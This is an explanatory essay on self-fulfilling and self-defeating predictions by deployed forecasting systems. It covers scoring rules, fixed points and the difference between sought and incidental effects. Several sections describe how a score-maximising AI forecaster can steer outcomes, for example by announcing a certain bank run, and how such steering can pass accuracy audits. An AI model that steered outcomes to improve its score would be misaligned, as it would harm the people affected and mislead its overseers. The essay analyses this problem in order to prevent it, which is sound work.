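# Sought and incidental self-fulfilling predictions in deployed forecasting systems

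## How a forecast can change the outcome it describes

A forecast about people can change what those people do, and so change the event it describes. Bank runs are the standard example. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so it cannot repay everyone on the same day, and a customer who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers consider it when deciding whether to withdraw. If the published probability is high, some of them will take their money out, which makes a run more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this newspaper as an example of a prediction that influences its own outcome.

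Suppose the system publishes a 90% probability of a bank run, and the run happens. The forecast was a sought self-fulfilling prediction if the system, or the process that trained it, selected 90% because that number would help cause a run and so produce a good accuracy record. It was an incidental one if the system selected 90% only as its estimate of the probability, and the number's effect on readers played no part. Knowing that the run happened is not enough to tell which kind it was.

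### Reaction functions and fixed points

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, and the event then happens with probability f(p). The reaction function f captures the combined effect of everything readers do in response to the forecast. The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. It can differ from f(0), because a newspaper that prints "0%" gives its readers information they may act on.

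The steepness of the curve is called the response slope, α. It is the number of percentage points the event's probability moves for each point the published forecast moves. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, it stays 70% whatever the forecaster announces, so f(p) = 0.7 for every p, the curve is flat, and α is zero. For the bank, the curve slopes upward, so α is positive.

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct once it is public, so that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the event after forecast p is published. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty for a forecaster with influence, because a reader can conclude nothing useful from p if p and f(p) can differ greatly. But a forecast can be a fixed point without having any influence. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% whatever the forecast, then 70% is the only fixed point.

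Other forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that publishing them makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a road jams on 90% of mornings when nobody forecasts the traffic, and more commuters stay at home when the forecast is worse, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes the baseline of 90% cuts that probability to 45%, so the forecast is badly wrong. A forecaster who allows for the drivers who stay at home can still be accurate by publishing 60%, because the probability of a jam is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 60%.

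### Scoring a forecast that has no influence

People who pay or train forecasters need a way to grade probabilities. A proper scoring rule is a grading formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability it believes, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, equivalent to the Brier score that weather forecasters use. For an event that either happens or does not, it comes to

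score = 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens, and 1 − 2p² if it does not.

Take the 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, which averages to 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. A bolder forecaster who reports 0.9 scores 0.98 in the rain but −0.62 in the dry, for an average of 0.50. A timid forecaster who reports 0.5 gets 0.50 in either case. The general pattern is visible in the formula for the average. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

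1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The middle term penalizes distance from the truth and is zero only at p = q. The last term measures how uncertain the event is. The weather forecaster's report can't change the last term, so the forecaster scores best by reporting honestly. For the newspaper's system, q is f(p), so the choice of p affects both terms and the argument for honesty no longer holds.

### The bank-run function

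Oesterheld and colleagues give the newspaper's readers a definite reaction function, with numbers made up for illustration:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product of the three brackets is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and only then. At those values f(p) = p, so the bank has exactly three fixed points. If the newspaper publishes 10%, the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, the chance is 90%. Between the fixed points the outcome misses the forecast by a few points:

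| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The largest error anywhere on the curve is 8.1 points, at a forecast of zero. These readers follow the newspaper so closely that almost any number it prints turns out roughly right, so checking its forecasts against later events would reveal little error. If the baseline were 10%, a forecast of 90% would raise the danger to the bank by 80 points and still be perfectly accurate.

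Small errors in the forecast shrink near two of the three fixed points and grow near the other. Multiplying out the brackets gives f(p) = −1.5p³ + 2.4p² − 0.035p + 0.081, whose slope is −4.5p² + 4.8p − 0.035. The slope is 0.4 at the 10% forecast, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. If the newspaper prints a figure one point too high, and then corrects it to whatever the probability of a run has become, the error near 10% shrinks to about 0.4 of a point at the first correction and keeps shrinking with later ones. Near 90% it shrinks to about 0.64 of a point. Near 60% it grows to about 1.2 points and then grows again, because each change in the forecast leads readers to change the probability of a run by a larger amount.

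So 60% is an unstable fixed point. A forecast of exactly 60% is correct, but if the newspaper starts at 55% and keeps correcting itself in this way, its forecast falls to about 22% after ten rounds and continues toward 10%. If it starts at 65%, its forecast rises to about 83% after ten rounds and continues toward 90%. The newspaper honestly reports the latest probability in every correction, but its starting figure determines whether the bank ends up fairly safe or very likely to face a run.

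### The debate of 1928 to 1954

Social scientists argued for decades over whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of a social event. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought it was impossible. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) recounts that he used a stay at Harvard to write a book on economic forecasting, published in Austria in 1928. He argued that economies are too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service was looking for in its charts. He also objected on logical grounds, writing that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

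Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can work that out too, and then Holmes should go on to Dover. Morgenstern considered this paradox insoluble and thought it could only be worse in an economy, which has many more than two people. A forecaster would have to adjust for the public's reaction, then for its reaction to that adjustment, and so on without end.

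An endless chain of revisions can still converge on a correct forecast. On the road with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a forecaster who starts at 90% and keeps revising to match the latest probability will publish 45%, then 67.5%, then 56.25%, then about 61.9%. These forecasts approach 60%, which is correct because f(0.6) = 0.6.

The public's reaction to a forecast can also prove it right. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this pattern, defining it as a false definition of the situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, a sound institution with plenty of ready money. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers in front of the tellers, although payday is Saturday. They have heard a rumour that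 the bank is insolvent. The queues lengthen as anxious depositors attract more, and by the end of the next day the rumour is true. Merton thought the pattern peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He mentioned the opposite pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which is hard to apply when nothing made the belief true or false until people acted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces this requirement with a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. In a bank run, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, a second sees this, comes to the same belief and withdraws, and so on until the bank fails. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved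 misread this sequence and think their belief was true from the start. This mistake is easy to make because some banks fail when they really are insolvent, and a forecast of failure then only describes them. For a reaction function, the counterfactual test is whether f(p) would have been different for a different p.

The reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, in two papers that both relied on a theorem from topology: *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and a paper by Herbert Simon on how polls affect voters. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the first argument in detail. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the price that a forecaster has announced. Solving the market's equations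 without an announcement gives the correct private prediction, the counterpart of the baseline. With an announcement, the actual price becomes a function of the announced one. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that if this function is bounded and continuous (a small enough change in the announcement never makes the price jump), there is some announced price that the actual price will equal.

For a single event, if f is continuous, there is always a fixed point, a forecast p for which f(p) = p. Because f(p) is a probability, the gap f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so by continuity it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. A forecaster who can work out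 what would happen without an announcement, and how people will respond to one, can also find an announcement that will prove accurate.

That second piece of knowledge is hard to get, so a correct public forecast may exist that no one is able to find. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and a change in credibility changes the correct forecast. If half the commuters stopped reading the traffic forecast, the road's curve might become 0.9 − 0.25p, and the correct figure would rise from 60% to 72%.

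The proof also assumes continuity, and it fails without it. If every commuter stays at home when the forecast is 50% or more and drives otherwise, the chance of a jam is 10% after any forecast of 50% or more and 90% after any lower one, so no forecast is correct. This is a version of Morgenstern's paradox that the 1954 proofs do not rule out. People in real crowds seldom share one threshold, and where thresholds are spread out, the curve is close to smooth. A count of voters or depositors still moves in whole-number steps, but in a large population the steps are small and a forecast can be very nearly correct. The philosophical dispute continued, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) tried to refute Simon's use of the theorem.

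Later economists upheld the result with qualifications. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct prediction.

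Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that such predictions exist without giving an efficient way to find them, and provides one. The method learns from samples of what happens after forecasts go out, so the forecaster need not know the reaction function in advance. The function need not be continuous either, because the forecaster may choose its forecast partly at random. On the road with the single threshold, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%. The forecasts would average 50%, and jams would occur on half of all mornings. Perdomo guarantees that forecasts match outcomes on average under every test in a chosen collection, and these forecasts would pass a test that treats 49% and 51% as the same. They would still be of little use to commuters, since the real chance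 of a jam on any given morning is either 90% or 10%. Perdomo also proves more generally that forecasts can pass a very demanding set of such tests and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

### More than one correct forecast

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one correct public forecast, but there may be more than one, and the number depends heavily on the direction in which people react. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. Where hermits dominate, a higher forecast lowers the probability of the event, so the curve f falls as p rises. A continuous falling curve can meet the rising line f(p) = p only once, so the situations that worried Morgenstern have a single correct forecast as long as reactions are continuous.

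Depositors are trackers, so their curve rises, and a rising curve can meet the line several times. It can meet the line at most once if the response slope stays below some limit less than 1 everywhere, a condition that Oesterheld and colleagues take from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If there were fixed points at both 10% and 90%, for example, the outcome would have to rise by 80 points when the forecast rose by 80 points, which is impossible if the slope is always below 1. In the bank-run function, the slope is above 1 for every forecast between 30% and about 77%, which allows three fixed points.

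Three answers are correct, so an instruction to be accurate does not determine which one the newspaper's system should publish. Depositors and the bank would much prefer 10% to 90%. The quadratic score ranks the fixed points by how confident the forecast is, so it gives the same expected reward for a correct 10% as for a correct 90%.

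## What makes a self-fulfilling prediction sought or incidental

The bank run looks the same whether or not the newspaper's system selected its 90% forecast to cause it. To tell the two cases apart, one could ask what the forecaster was trying to achieve, why this forecast or model was kept over others, or how the forecast would have differed if publishing it had had a different effect. These questions usually give the same answer, but the third has to be revised before anyone can apply it to forecasters.

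### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines as well as people. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payout, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend the damage to the car, because he would still want the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

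Now suppose the newspaper's owner has bet against the bank and picks a forecast of 90% to start a run. If a run were also sure to follow a forecast of 10%, that forecast would suit the owner equally, so the owner intends the run. An editor who only wants to be accurate would have no reason to switch to 10%, because the forecast would be badly wrong when the run happened.

The definition is less useful for a system that steers in order to raise its score. That system would also lose by publishing 10% before a run that was certain to happen, because the score compares the number with the outcome. Comparing 90% with 10% therefore doesn't distinguish this system from the honest editor, even though the system chose 90% for its effect. Another problem is finding out what is "good" for an AI system. Ward and colleagues offer a version that relies only on behaviour, but it matches the original only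 if the system responds optimally to changes in its environment and adapts only to benefit from them.

### Selection history

A forecast's selection history is the account of why it, or the model that produced it, was kept. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI forecaster based on the distinction between "prediction of consequences" and "selection for consequences". The predictor may answer questions about what its own forecasts will cause, since those effects are facts about the world like any others. But its training must never reward, rank or keep a predictor because of what its answers cause. A developer who releases several versions of a model and keeps the one with the smallest errors would also break this rule, because that version may have had small errors by making its own forecasts come true.

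This criterion works for systems that have no intentions, and it matches the definition of a sought prediction most closely. It is difficult to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know how a developer chose a model, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour that its training ignored consequences. Even if training did ignore them, a model could still compare the effects of possible forecasts when it answers, so the history has to include that step.

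### The counterfactual test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues suggest using this kind of adaptation to separate directed influence from incidental influence.

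In forecasting, the test is to hold all the evidence about the world constant, change only the forecast's effect on the outcome, and see whether the forecast changes. An honest forecaster fails this test. In the traffic example, the correct forecast rises from 60% to 72% if half the commuters stop reading it. An honest forecaster makes that change only because its influence has shrunk, and it is right to do so because the smaller influence changes the outcome. A forecaster that ignored its effect on readers and published 90% both times would pass the test, but it would be wrong by 45 points before the change and by 22.5 points after it.

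The test can also miss steering, because a model that stops learning after training will not adapt to anything, however strongly its training favoured forecasts that came true. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by including the process that made the system. A thermostat would keep doing the same thing if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. By their definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process.

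Repairing the test for forecasters starts with the set of forecasts that would be correct once published. An honest forecaster tries to publish one of them, and if its influence changes the set, its forecast changes too. A steering forecaster favours one of these forecasts over another, or publishes something outside the set, to improve its score or influence the outcome. The road example has only one such forecast, or fixed point, so a forecaster that always publishes it cannot steer. The bank-run function has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, a correct forecast of 10% or 90% earns 0.82 on average, while a correct forecast of 60% earns only 0.52. A system that avoids 60% for that reason is steering, even though every forecast it publishes is accurate.

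Bengio and colleagues express part of this idea as a symmetry. If two fixed points were equally probable beforehand, swapping their labels should not affect an honest predictor. The repaired test still depends on why a forecaster favours an answer, since a forecaster can also miss every fixed point by mistake. Selection history therefore remains the definition, and the counterfactual test provides evidence about that history.

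### Why a fixed point need not be sought

It is easy to equate sought forecasts with fixed points, partly because of how researchers use the words. Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" as another name for a fixed point, which makes a correct rain forecast self-fulfilling. But whether a forecast is correct once published and why someone selected it are independent matters. The bank provides an example of every combination, if its baseline risk of a run is 10%:

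| | Fixed point | Not a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| **Sought** | The owner, who has bet against the bank, selects 90% over 10%. The chance of a run becomes 90%. | A system selects 100% because it earns 0.892 on average, more than any fixed point. The chance of a run becomes 94.6%. |
| **Incidental** | A system starts at 65% and keeps correcting itself to the latest probability until it settles at 90%. The chance of a run becomes 90%. | A data error leads a system to estimate 30%, which it publishes in good faith. The chance of a run becomes 24.6%. |

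Accuracy can't distinguish the owner's forecast from the one that settled at 90%, since both are exactly right. An inaccurate forecast may still have been chosen for its effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that forecasts with the best expected score are usually not fixed points, meaning they don't match the probabilities that result from making them.

A predictor can also steer outcomes through a long run of correct forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that steps left or right along a line. If the published probability of a step to the right is anywhere from 25% to 75%, the actual probability equals it, so every forecast in that range is a fixed point. A predictor could publish 75% whenever the marker was to the left of position 10, and 25% whenever it was to the right. Each forecast would be correct, but together they would move the marker to position 10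 and keep it nearby. An auditor would find nothing wrong by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but would see the pattern by plotting the forecasts against the marker's position.

### Hard cases

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the same proposed forecaster, gives an example of a sought prediction. A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup has to predict the result of a match, and he can make his prediction accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the match. Suppose Brazil would lose 20% of the time if he tried his best, but he can guarantee a defeat. He could predict a 20% chance of defeat and play properly, or predict certain defeat and throw the match. Both options are self-consistent, but the first earns an average quadratic score of 0.68 and the second earns 1. He chooses defeat for the higher score, so the prediction is sought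 under every criterion. Ward and colleagues' definition works well here because throwing the match is a separate act from predicting the result. If Brazil were certain to lose anyway, he might as well play properly.

LawZero also says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs, in a minimal sense, if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. If anticipated consequences count, this definition is too broad to separate the footballer from an honest forecaster. The traffic forecaster who publishes 60% instead of 90% because some drivers will respond to the forecast by staying at home would also care in this sense.

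Foreseeing an effect is different from seeking it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes doctors who test a patient in a coma and predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Based on this prognosis and the patient's interests, they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Everyone involved knew that a poor prognosis would lead to this decision, but nobody wanted a poor outcome as such. The prediction came from the tests, so it is incidental, just as the damage to Alice's car was a side effect of Bob's fire. That doesn't absolve anyone, because Bob still knew about the car, and some legal concepts of intent include side effects that are almost certain. Similarly, an editor who knows that an accurate forecast will close a bank still has to decide whether to print it.

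Foresight creates another difficulty when there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would be correct if issued, because someone has to choose among them. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and a separate program chooses among the fixed points using explicit rules that people can audit. If the program chooses a forecast of 10% over one of 90% to protect the bank, that choice is sought, although the predictor's estimates are not. A sought prediction can be benign, and in this case the designers have written down their reasons for it.

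A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without searching for one. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John Maxwell (2019) imagines people repeatedly putting the same question to an AI forecaster, which accounts each time for its previous answer and how people will respond to it. The answers change until the machine begins to repeat one, which is a fixed point it has "inadvertently discovered". The final answer survives because publishing it makes it true, but the machine never compares what two answers would cause, whereas a developer makes such a comparison when keeping whichever model's predictions came true most often. The machine only corrects each answer to fit its new prediction and stops at the first answer that needs no correction.

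The boundary is less clear when the machine can plan ahead. Maxwell, crediting a comment by Abram Demski, notes that it might predict the whole sequence of corrections and publish the end point immediately. The published prediction is still incidental if the machine only runs the same corrections in advance, but it is sought if the machine works out several possible end points and chooses the one with the best score.

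An institution can use a model to seek a self-fulfilling effect that the model was not trained to produce. King and Mertens imagine a devious police captain who receives honest predictions of crime "hotspots" and orders extra-vigilant patrols there so that the predictions will come true. As with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, the classification depends on how much of the surrounding system one includes. The effect is incidental if one considers only the model, but sought if one includes the captain. An audit of the model's training would find no sign that anyone sought it.

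Sometimes people plant a prediction with no honest model behind it. King and Mertens recount the Oak School experiment of the 1960s, in which researchers told teachers that a test had identified children about to make remarkable intellectual gains, when they had actually picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils showed significantly greater gains in IQ than the others. The researchers sought this effect, while the teachers thought the predictions were ordinary ones. King and Mertens also cite a later review that cautions against overstating the size of such effects.

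Some argue that deliberate self-fulfilment works only while some of those involved are unaware of it. Once everyone knows that a prediction is just a means of producing its outcome, it no longer functions as a prediction. This argument is weaker for an openly chosen fixed point. Depositors who know that a program picked 10% over 90% can still rely on the 10%, as long as knowing this doesn't change how they react.

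### Warnings meant to fail

Many US school districts use early-warning systems that estimate each student's chance of graduating, so that staff can help those at risk. If the help works, the student graduates and the correct warning looks like an error. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) uses this example to distinguish forecasting outcomes from steering people towards better ones, and shows that the choice of loss function (the penalty that training tries to minimize) can encode either aim. Let y be 1 if the student graduates and 0 if not, and let ŷ be the prediction. A system meant to forecast can minimize the squared error (ŷ − y)², which is small whenever the prediction is accurate, even if the student does not graduate. One meant to steer can minimize 1 − y, which is lower if the student graduates, whatever the prediction was.

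Training for accuracy and training to steer can lead a system to report different numbers. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without help. If the system reports 40%, the school provides a tutor and the chance rises to 70%. If it reports 20%, the school provides a full-time mentor and the chance rises to 85%. The average squared error is 0.30 for the first report and 0.55 for the second, so a system trained for accuracy would report 40% rather than 20%. The average steering loss is 0.30 for the first report and 0.15 for the second, so a system trained to steer would report 20%.

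A report of 20% would be a sought self-defeating prediction, because the system would have chosen the number for its effect. The report of 40% is a more common and more defensible warning. It is the system's actual estimate of the baseline, and the school seeks an effect only by acting on it. It misleads only readers who mistake it for a forecast of what will happen with the tutor's help, and a label such as "without extra help" would prevent that mistake.

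A warning that helps prevent the outcome it predicts can still damage the forecaster's reputation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect their outcomes, notes that people may lose trust when potentially accurate predictions don't come true. Records of what happened after each warning would help, but schools may not have them. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, and the state's education department maintained that the predictions could lead to interventions that keep students from dropping out. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no guidance on how to act on the scores, and no one systematically collected data on what they did. Without such data, if a student graduated despite a warning, the warning may have led to effective help or may simply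 have been wrong.

### What is wrong with a true prediction

King and Mertens argue that a bad outcome is not the only reason to object to a self-fulfilling prediction. They define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that someone or something treats as credible enough to use, and that comes true because of how that use affects a system sensitive to it. The definition includes cases in which the outcome would have happened anyway by another route. For example, a pupil might succeed because a hopeful teacher sets harder work, but would otherwise have found some other motivation and still succeeded. A reaction function would not reveal this influence, because the probability of success is the same with or without the prediction.

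Their main explanation for such cases is what they call a process mistake, which means treating something as independent of one's activity when that activity affects it. A credit agency treats a person's risk of default as a fact to discover, although a bad score makes loans more expensive and default more likely. The analyst thinks she is only predicting, the lender thinks he is only acting on a prediction, and neither expects to be held responsible for the default.

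Process mistakes are hard to notice when the prediction comes true. King and Mertens illustrate this with three police captains whose prediction software has developed a bug that makes it pick crime hotspots essentially at random. The first captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. They record more crime there, even if people commit no more of it than before, so the predictions appear to be right and the captain gets little or no sign of the bug. The second only rotates which officers patrol the hotspots, finds that crime is no higher there than elsewhere, and starts looking for the fault. The third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and also sees the predictions fail.

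Checking forecasts against outcomes, normally a sensible precaution, gives false reassurance when the forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictions were arbitrary at the start and the system never updated them, but they became more accurate because the participants adapted to them. Someone who looked only at the results could easily have credited the AI with foresight.

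Apparent success can also reinforce itself through two loops that King and Mertens describe. In a credibility loop, people rely more heavily on a source because their own reliance made it look accurate. In an outcome loop, the altered outcomes become data for the next predictions. King and Mertens note that a controlled study, with a comparison group for whom nobody uses the predictions, could reveal the predictions' influence. Organizations often need to act before anyone can run such a study.

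Almost all of these concerns also apply to incidental predictions, which are King and Mertens's standard case. A forecast that comes true hides errors regardless of why it was selected, and feedback loops can arise without anyone wanting them. The gap in accountability is often widest when the effect is incidental, because nobody set out to produce it. Others can at least demand an explanation from a newspaper owner who starts a run to win a bet. But if a training process selected the prediction, there may be no such person to question, even when the prediction was sought.

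An incidental self-fulfilling forecast can push a bank towards failure or safety, depending on the data and on where the forecaster started. A forecaster that steers outcomes to improve its score adds a problem, because it pushes towards whichever outcomes it can make most predictable, good or bad. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this undesirable even when the forecasts are approximately accurate.

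## What a score-maximising forecaster does with its influence

A forecaster whose pay or training depends only on accuracy can still gain by changing the outcome. If its forecast is p and the reaction function is f, its expected quadratic score is

1 − 2(p − f(p))² − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first penalty is for inaccuracy. The second is for uncertainty, and it is 0.5 when the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster that can influence the outcome can reduce both penalties, so it may score better by accepting some inaccuracy to make the outcome more predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the Brier score in the same way and describes reducing the uncertainty penalty as manipulation towards easier problems.

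Researchers write the expected score as S(p, f(p)) because the forecast p affects it twice, once as the report and once by influencing the outcome probabilities f(p). A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a higher S(p, f(p)). A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score higher with f(p) held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a performatively stable forecast is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p.

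### Learning and steering

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) concludes that there are two ways to be good at prediction when predictions have effects. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means moving the world to a state where errors are smaller. To separate them, one can score a new forecast against current conditions and then against the conditions it brings about. The difference between the two scores is due to steering.

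Suppose the newspaper has been publishing a 10% chance of a run on the bank, which is correct and earns 0.82 on average. It now considers publishing 100%. If readers did not react, the chance of a run would stay at 10% and the new forecast would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, which is 1.62 worse. Because readers do react, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the forecast earns 0.892. Steering therefore adds 1.692, slightly more than the 1.62 lost by misstating the current chance.

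A forecaster that can't change anyone's behaviour can improve its score only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a firm that must accept the market price, and a forecaster with influence to a firm large enough to set the price. They also show that, under regularity conditions, the gain from steering people is at most a constant times the forecaster's performative power, which is the average amount by which it can change their behaviour.

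### The best forecast for the bank

For the bank-run function, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), the two penalties work out as follows:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
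| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

The system gets its highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which scores better than any of the three correct forecasts. Compared with a correct forecast of 90%, it loses 0.006 from lower accuracy and gains 0.078 from lower uncertainty. The expected score is still rising when the forecast reaches 100%, so the system stops there only because a probability can't be higher.

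A system that maximizes this score therefore harms the bank and misinforms the forecast's readers. If the baseline risk was 10%, publishing 100% raises it by almost 85 percentage points. The forecast also presents a run as certain to depositors and regulators, although the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding one. That chance matters to anyone deciding whether to attempt a rescue.

A forecast of 100% scores best because these readers can push the chance of a run up to 94.6% but can't push it below about 8%, so the outcome is more predictable at the high end. The score doesn't reward runs themselves. If the curve were reversed, the same system would protect the bank, and it would understate the remaining danger. The best forecast at the low end already understates the danger, with a published figure of 3% and a real risk of 8.2%.

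Changing the scoring rule does not remove the incentive. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. A forecaster would never announce 100% under this rule if there was any chance of being wrong, because the penalty would be infinite. But the forecast with the highest expected score for the bank is about 97%, and a run then happens about 94% of the time.

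### Why honesty is almost never optimal

The incentive is clearest in a milder case. Suppose a concert has a 70% chance of selling out if the published forecast is 70%, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point (a response slope of 0.25). Then 70% is the only fixed point.

If the forecaster publishes 71% instead, the chance of selling out becomes 70.25%. The forecast is now off by 0.75 percentage points, which lowers the expected score by about 0.0001 because the penalty depends on the square of the error. The outcome is also slightly more predictable, which raises the expected score by about 0.0020, nearly twenty times the loss. Each further point of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the one before, and the expected score is highest at a forecast of 80%. The concert then sells out 72.5% of the time, and the expected score is 0.59 instead of 0.58.

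Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Slightly misstating a correct forecast barely lowers the expected score directly, while the effect on the outcome usually raises it if the misstatement is in the right direction. For forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%, there are two exceptions. The reaction curve may be exactly flat at the fixed point, so that a small misstatement changes nothing, or the fixed point may lie exactly where the forecaster would score the same whether or not the event happened, which is 50% for the quadratic score. A smooth reaction function drawn at random from a distribution that gives no exact value or slope a positive probability has zero chance of meeting either exception.

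The theorem does not cover fixed points at 0% or 100%. If announcing that a run was certain made it certain, that forecast would be honest and would earn the maximum score. The theorem also excludes cases like the weather, where the curve is flat everywhere. It does not show that the errors are large. With a response slope of 0.01, the best forecast for the concert would be 70.2%, and the gain over an honest 70% would be less than 0.00001.

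An earlier result gives an exact formula for reactions that follow a straight line. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, assumes that a forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. If the fixed point is p* and the response slope α is below 0.5, the best forecast under the quadratic score is

p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0% and 100% if this falls outside the range. The forecaster exaggerates when p* is above 50% and understates when it is below, so in both cases its forecasts are too confident.

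Chan also considers fining forecasters when an audit catches a misstatement, with larger misstatements more likely to be caught. No fine, however heavy, makes the honest forecast optimal, except when the true probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected fine grows with the square of the misstatement, so it is also almost zero when the misstatement is small. But fines can reduce the problem considerably. In the concert example, adding an expected fine of 4.5 times the squared misstatement to Chan's version of the quadratic score lowers the best forecast from 80% to 71%. The auditor would need some independent knowledge of the true probability to impose this fine, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm at all.

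When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the direction of the misstatement reverses. In the traffic example, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the correct forecast is 60%, but the best-scoring forecast is 57.5%, because it brings out a few more drivers and raises the chance of a jam to 61.25%. The forecaster understates the risk of a jam to make one more certain, which improves its score by only 0.0025.

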